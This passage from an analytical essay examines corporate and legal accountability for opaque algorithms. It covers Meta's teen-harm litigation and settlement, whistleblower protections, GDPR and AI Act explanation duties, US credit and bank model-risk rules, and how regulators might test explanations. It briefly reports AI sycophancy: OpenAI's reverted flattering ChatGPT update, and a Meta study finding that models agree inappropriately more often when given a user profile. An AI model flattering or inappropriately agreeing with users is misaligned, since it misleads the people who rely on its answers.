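This case is evidence against the idea that understanding alone leads to correction. Facebook's researchers could work out what was happening without seeing inside a neural network, because the point system was a written rule and its likely effect on arguments was fairly obvious. They had an explanation, evidence and a proposal, but they couldn't make the decision. Once the documents leaked, they were far more damaging than a vague complaint would have been, because they showed what managers had been told. Critch and Russell's argument depends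 on this kind of exposure being possible, since clear internal knowledge frightens managers only if outsiders have some way of getting it.

OpenAI reversed its update in days, while Facebook argued about its ranking for years. Better intentions at OpenAI may partly explain the difference, but its problem was also easier to notice and undo. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery and share examples, and OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore. Facebook's users had no way to see that the ranking had made people's posts angrier, and a wider fix might have reduced the activity that the ranking change was meant to restore.

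### What courts have done with internal research

No court has ruled on the 2018 ranking change itself. The largest cases since then concern harm to children and teenagers, and Meta's own research is important to them. According to Fortune (2026), 29 state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 after a nationwide investigation that began in 2021. They alleged that features such as infinite scroll and push notifications exploited adolescents to maximise engagement. They also alleged that internal research had linked Instagram use to depression, anxiety and worries about body image, and that Meta minimised or concealed this in public.

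The research also mattered legally. The states relied on consumer-protection laws and a federal children's privacy law, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies from misleading their customers, so a company that calls its product safe faces much greater legal risk if its own scientists have written that it isn't.

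On 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles jury also found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

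The states' trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. On the first day, a former Facebook employee testified that the company had downplayed internal research and other warnings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with most of the states for up to $17.1 billion, so the court never decided whether Meta had hidden what its researchers knew. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, as Tech Policy Press noted.

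Under the settlement, Meta has to limit teenagers' time on its apps and their access late at night. It will also share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy workers. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will assess how Meta carries out the safety measures and whether they work. These terms are closer to the rival view than to Critch and Russell's, because they rely on outsiders measuring what happens to users. But the states probably wouldn't have won them so quickly without years of internal documents as evidence.

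### Why a company might prefer not to know

If Meta had never studied teenagers, the states would have had less to quote, so a general counsel at another company who followed the trial might well advise against commissioning a similar study.

The reasoning can be put in numbers, all of them invented. A company thinks there is a 40% chance that its feed harms teenagers. If it does a study and finds harm, it will have to fix the feed, because ignoring the result would be ruinous if it came out. The fix would cost $300 million in lost advertising. If the company does no study, outsiders have only a 10% chance of proving any harm that exists, and a court would then award $500 million:

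expected cost of studying = 0.4 × $300 million = $120 million

expected cost of not studying = 0.4 × 0.1 × $500 million = $20 million

Not knowing costs the company $100 million less. Making its systems easier to understand wouldn't change this much, since its managers don't want to look. But if outsiders could prove the harm 60% of the time, not knowing would also cost $120 million, and at any higher rate the study would be worth doing. Good outcome audits from outside might therefore be the best way to get companies to understand their own products. On this point, internal understanding may well depend on external audits, though the two are usually presented as rival approaches.

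The example leaves out some reasons a company might want to know. Where liability depends on negligence, a deliberate failure to look can count against the company. Looking also gives the company a chance to find and fix a problem while it is still small. Managers may also care whether teenagers are all right.

Some evidence suggests that companies restrict such research. Court filings by US school districts, made public in November 2025, describe a 2020 study at Meta called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. According to the filings, Meta then ended the work and decided internally that existing media coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee compared staying silent to what tobacco companies had done with their research on cigarettes. Meta replied that it had stopped the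 study because the method was flawed.

That reply has some basis, because people who give up Facebook for a week know they have, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But a scientist worried about this would normally design a better study, and the school districts allege that Meta didn't.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees also told Congress that company lawyers had blocked or shaped research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in that part of its business since 2022. The number of approvals doesn't show which questions researchers were free to ask.

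Meta still publishes some uncomfortable work. In their 2026 paper, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that giving a model a profile of the user makes it agree inappropriately more often, by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. That result is unwelcome for any company that sells personalised assistants, but it comes from standardised test questions, not from what happened to Meta's users, so a lawyer would have much less reason to worry about it.

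### Protection for staff who speak to outsiders

If managers won't act and may not want to know, worried employees can go to a regulator or a journalist, but at considerable risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of company equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and that uncertainty alone might discourage her former colleagues.

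The United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers. Most laws cover people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a system that raises sign-ups at users' expense may be perfectly legal. The main options would apply to X-corp's employees roughly as follows:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Would it help X-corp's employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Illegality, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | No |
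| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts | Mainly people who report on listed companies | Fraud on investors and similar offences | Only if X-corp had misled investors |
| California's SB 53 | Certain staff at developers of the most advanced AI | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself | Almost certainly not |
| New York's whistleblower law | Workers in New York | Illegality, or a danger to the public | Possibly |
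| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | People who work on AI in private companies | Illegality, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Possibly |

Haugen used the second route. Her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Facebook had misled investors about problems it knew of. She could argue this because she had documents to compare with the company's public statements. X-corp's employees had only a suspicion, and X-corp may never have said anything to investors that contradicted it.

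California's 2025 safety law for advanced AI, SB 53, gives whistleblowers narrow protections. It covers a safety warning only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of people one at a time would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people the law protects. It now applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the ratings team who noticed a problem might have no protection.

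The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who warn of a danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, though they say it has gaps.

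Even this bill might not cover the complaint at X-corp, which was about missing evidence. A company's lawyers could argue that missing evidence isn't a "specific" danger. OpenAI's testers, who thought a model felt slightly off, would have had an even weaker case. Under the bill, an employee needs a reasonable belief rather than proof, but she has to be able to name the danger.

A better understanding of the system could help staff get their concerns acted on. Suppose an engineer at the fictional file-sharing service could show that version B gave the links that expired soonest to the users who needed their files most. Her warning would then be specific, and she would have a better claim to protection, at least if those users included hospitals or others whose safety was at stake. A count of clicks on dead links could help her nearly as much. In both cases she needs access to the system or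 its data, and managers who would prefer not to know about the problem can take that access away.

Some authorities are trying to make it easier for staff to report concerns. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged people at AI companies to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, and offered a secure website that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity protects staff even when their concern doesn't meet a legal definition of danger, but the details an investigator needs may reveal who wrote the complaint.

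Good evidence doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Unlike X-corp's employees, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had data measuring the harm an AI tool was doing to veterans' claims. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the department approved his blog and later let him go.

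## Whether the law should require companies to be able to explain

X-corp broke no rule by running a testing system that auditors couldn't follow. Critch and Russell conclude that professional codes, regulators and laws have to turn safer methods into standards that companies can't ignore, because inventing the methods isn't enough. They also warn that strict rules adopted in only some places may do more to move harmful algorithms elsewhere than to stop them.

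The European Union and the United States both have rules that affect automated decisions, but their requirements differ. A law can require a company's staff to understand a system, require the company to explain the system to outsiders, or only require the company to keep records.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known in court as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a bad risk. According to the judgment, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

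The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule, and the judgment became final. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more since then. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company owed her.

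The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be short and clear, so a company can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complex. If the score CK saw differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

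The company had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally let companies refuse access on that ground, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data. An expert in the Vienna case had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that the same calculation gave other people in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation. Under the ruling, an official or a judge could look at such a list for her.

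The case reflects poorly on compliance. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer because the CJEU only interprets the law. One lawsuit can't show how often companies break the rule, since people who get a good explanation don't sue. But CK had grounds for suspicion only because her score contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she might never have questioned it.

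The right may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's article on automated decisions as part of a plan to simplify digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council settled its position in October 2026 but has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing text still applies.

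### Explanations that a black box can supply

The CJEU suggested one kind of explanation that could be clear enough, which is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can do this without understanding its model at all, because it only has to change a fact and run the model again. Suppose an applicant scores 540 and needs 600 (the numbers are made up):

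| Change to her data | New score |
|---|---|
| Five more years at the same address | 610 |
| Ten years older | 605 |
| A postcode in a richer district | 620 |

The company could truthfully send her any of these. It would probably choose the first, and she would never learn that her postcode mattered more. None of them explains why her postcode affects the model's decision.

An explanation like this is still useful to her, since she may notice that the company has her address wrong. But it doesn't meet Critch and Russell's condition, because staff could send thousands of these letters without knowing what the model would do with a new kind of customer.

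### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, comes closer to requiring staff to understand AI decisions. Its strictest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including those companies use to screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' relevant abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and overrule or stop them. Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must also document each system's general logic, their main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. The systems must keep logs. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the company that made it to explain the main elements of the decision and AI's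 part in it.

An overseer can know a system's limits without knowing why it made a particular decision. For example, a recruiter might know that a hiring tool misjudges people who have worked part-time, and overrule it in those cases. Article 14 therefore requires less than Critch and Russell ask for, but more than the GDPR's right to information, which doesn't directly address what employees know.

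Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. The provision delaying these duties doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

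The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's AI Office starts full enforcement, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Commission can now demand a developer's documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, ask for access to its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

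These powers fit the rival view better than Critch and Russell's, because the Commission's experts could test a model even if its developer can't explain it.

### Why American lenders have to give reasons

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her its specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she didn't reach the minimum score. The reasons help her correct mistakes or improve her chances next time, and a lender that has to name them will find it harder to hide discrimination.

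According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the lender really used, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do. The commentary also accepts more than one way to pick the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case:

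| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Savings | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Under the first method, her biggest problem is length of employment, where she is 20 points short. Under the second, it is payment history, where she is 30 points short. The answers differ even though anyone can read the scoring system, and neither is false. With a neural network, the lender also has to estimate how much each factor mattered, and the estimate may be wrong.

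In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to use algorithms so complex that the lenders couldn't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence, and that lenders who estimated the reasons afterwards had to be able to check those estimates. This was very close to Critch and Russell's demand, but the CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

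The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems. The Act and Regulation B still apply to every lender, however complex its model. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day, mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the reasoning in any of them in its notice. The law firm Venable adds in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted some of the withdrawn positions. However, lenders no longer have a clear warning that the federal regulator will treat ignorance as a breach.

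A lender can legally use a model nobody can see inside if it can still find the true reasons for each refusal. It may not be able to, and then using the model for loan decisions is illegal. But the law doesn't require a readable formula, so Dario Amodei's remark that it keeps lenders from using such models is a little too strong.

### Informed challenge inside banks

In 2011, American bank regulators set out a fairly demanding standard for staff understanding in guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

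The guiding principle of the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge", which means informed and objective people look for a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They need a reason to be critical, the skill to find problems, and enough influence that managers act on what they find. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had the skill to notice a problem but not enough influence to get managers to act on it.

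The guidance also explains why a bank can't leave this to the people who use the model. Users are less likely to question results that benefit them, and they may believe a model is safe because its decisions look good for the bank. X-corp's managers judged their testing system in much the same way. The guidance told banks to document each model well enough that people who had never seen it could understand how it worked, its limits and its key assumptions. A bank that couldn't test a model properly before using it was supposed to tell senior managers and add other controls. It was supposed to reject a model with severe flaws.

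The main bank regulators replaced this text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but weakens much of what surrounded it:

- It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to work out suitable controls for these themselves.
- It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
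- Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.
- It recommends "adequate" documentation, without the old standard that a newcomer should be able to understand the model.

The regulators also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Until they issue new guidance, the current guidance doesn't cover the models that staff find hardest to understand.

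Regulators wrote both versions mainly to protect banks. The new version defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A lending model that made a steady profit by misleading customers might pass every internal challenge, unless somebody pointed out the legal risk.

### What directors have to know

Directors have a more general duty to keep themselves informed about the company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. If directors make no such effort, or ignore the problems it reveals, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

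*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report such problems to it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the business and the board itself needed a way to monitor it.

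By analogy, a company whose revenue depends on automated testing should have a system for informing its board when the testing hurts people. This duty might have helped X-corp's worried employees by giving them a way to take their complaint to the board when managers kept putting it off.

But directors could satisfy the duty with a quarterly report on complaints and test results, without anyone understanding why the winning variants did better. The duty also protects the company and its shareholders, not its users. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, which is difficult, and the successful claims have mostly involved breaches of safety or other laws. X-corp's shareholders were making a lot of money from a strategy that no law clearly prohibited.

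### What X-corp would face at the end of 2026

| Rule | Do staff have to understand the system? | What do outsiders get? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only as far as the explanation requires | An explanation for the person affected | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers must understand its abilities and limits | Records for regulators, an explanation for the person affected | Mostly from December 2027 |
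| AI Act, general-purpose models | Not directly | Documents and access for the Commission | The Commission can enforce it |
| US credit law | Only as far as the reasons require | The main reasons for a refusal | In force, without the 2022 guidance |
| US bank guidance | Yes, enough to challenge the model | Nothing for customers | Weaker since April 2026 |
| Delaware directors' duty | No, but the board needs reports on central risks | Nothing, unless shareholders sue | In force |

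X-corp could fall outside nearly all of these rules. Its software chooses between versions of a product and doesn't usually make legally significant decisions about individuals. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include product testing, and X-corp isn't a bank. If it ran a very large platform in Europe, the Digital Services Act would at least require it to pay for audits and describe its recommender system. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an investigator would first have to show both the manipulation and the harm, and X-corp's auditors got stuck trying to do that.

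Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that a company must be able to explain its automated testing to an auditor. Existing duties to explain mostly protect individuals who know a company has turned them down, but the users in the X-corp story don't know that anything has happened to them.

### Explaining a model bought from someone else

Many companies use models that they didn't build. In CK's case, the phone operator had bought the score from Dun & Bradstreet, which had the legal duty to explain it. This follows from an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that an agency itself makes the automated decision when lenders "draw strongly" on its score. The ruling makes sense, because the agency knows its method and the lender may not.

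If a shop uses another company's language model to decide on refunds, the shop makes the decisions and would have to explain any that the GDPR covers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' abilities and limits. The shop might learn from this documentation that the model handles sarcasm badly, but not why it refused a particular customer a refund.

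The 2011 bank guidance had sensible advice about models bought from outside sellers. It told banks to require evidence from the seller of how the model worked, how it had performed and what its limitations were. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs, watch how the outputs changed, and compare the model with others. The guidance also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the seller went out of business or the contract ended. The 2026 version still expects banks to develop an understanding of bought-in models but leaves out the advice about in-house knowledge.

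The shop could test its refund model in the same way, by editing a customer's message and checking whether the decision changes. This works only while the shop can still run the same version. Companies that sell access to language models regularly retire old versions, and a customer might complain months after the decision. So the shop should save the full input and the version number, and its contract should require the seller to keep that version available for as long as customers can bring a claim.

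### Complexity as an excuse

The best argument for a legal duty to explain is that it makes ignorance expensive. In the earlier invented example, a company saved $100 million in expected costs by not studying whether its feed harmed teenagers. Suppose the law also fined companies that couldn't explain what their feeds encourage teenagers to do, and that a regulator had an even chance of asking:

expected fine = 0.5 × fine

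Any fine above $200 million would cost X-corp more than it saved by staying ignorant. The regulator would only have to show that the company couldn't answer its question, which is much easier than proving that even one teenager had been hurt. X-corp's opacity would then count against it, as opacity does under the approval rules for medical equipment.

A strict duty could also keep useful models off the market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a readable model misses 12 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans and an opaque one misses 8. Most patients would choose the opaque model, and a law that banned it would lead to deaths. In credit, readable models predict defaults about as well as neural networks do, so a strict rule would harm borrowers very little. Applying one standard to both would be a mistake. The 2026 bank guidance seems to allow for this, since it says that for some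 models, comparing results with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind them.

Companies could also avoid the duty by paying someone to click "approve" on each of the software's decisions, because the GDPR's right covers only decisions that software makes alone. Regulators would have to check whether that person ever disagrees with the software.

False explanations are a bigger worry. A company that must explain every decision will produce explanations, and the easiest ones to produce only have to sound reasonable. TikTok told accounts that had never commented that they were seeing videos because of their comments. Most people who receive such an explanation can't check it. A duty to explain could then leave them worse off than if the company had admitted it didn't know, because they would stop asking.

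A regulator could reduce this problem by testing explanations, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It could pick 200 refusals at random, change only the facts that the company gave as its reasons, in the applicant's favour, and have the company run the cases again under supervision. If a lender blamed short employment and the applicant would still have been refused after 20 years in the same job, the lender would have to explain the mismatch. A few mismatches wouldn't show that the reasons were false, since an applicant can have several problems that are each enough for a refusal. But if most of the stated reasons made no difference to the score either, the regulator could fine the lender for giving false reasons, even if its staff had believed them.
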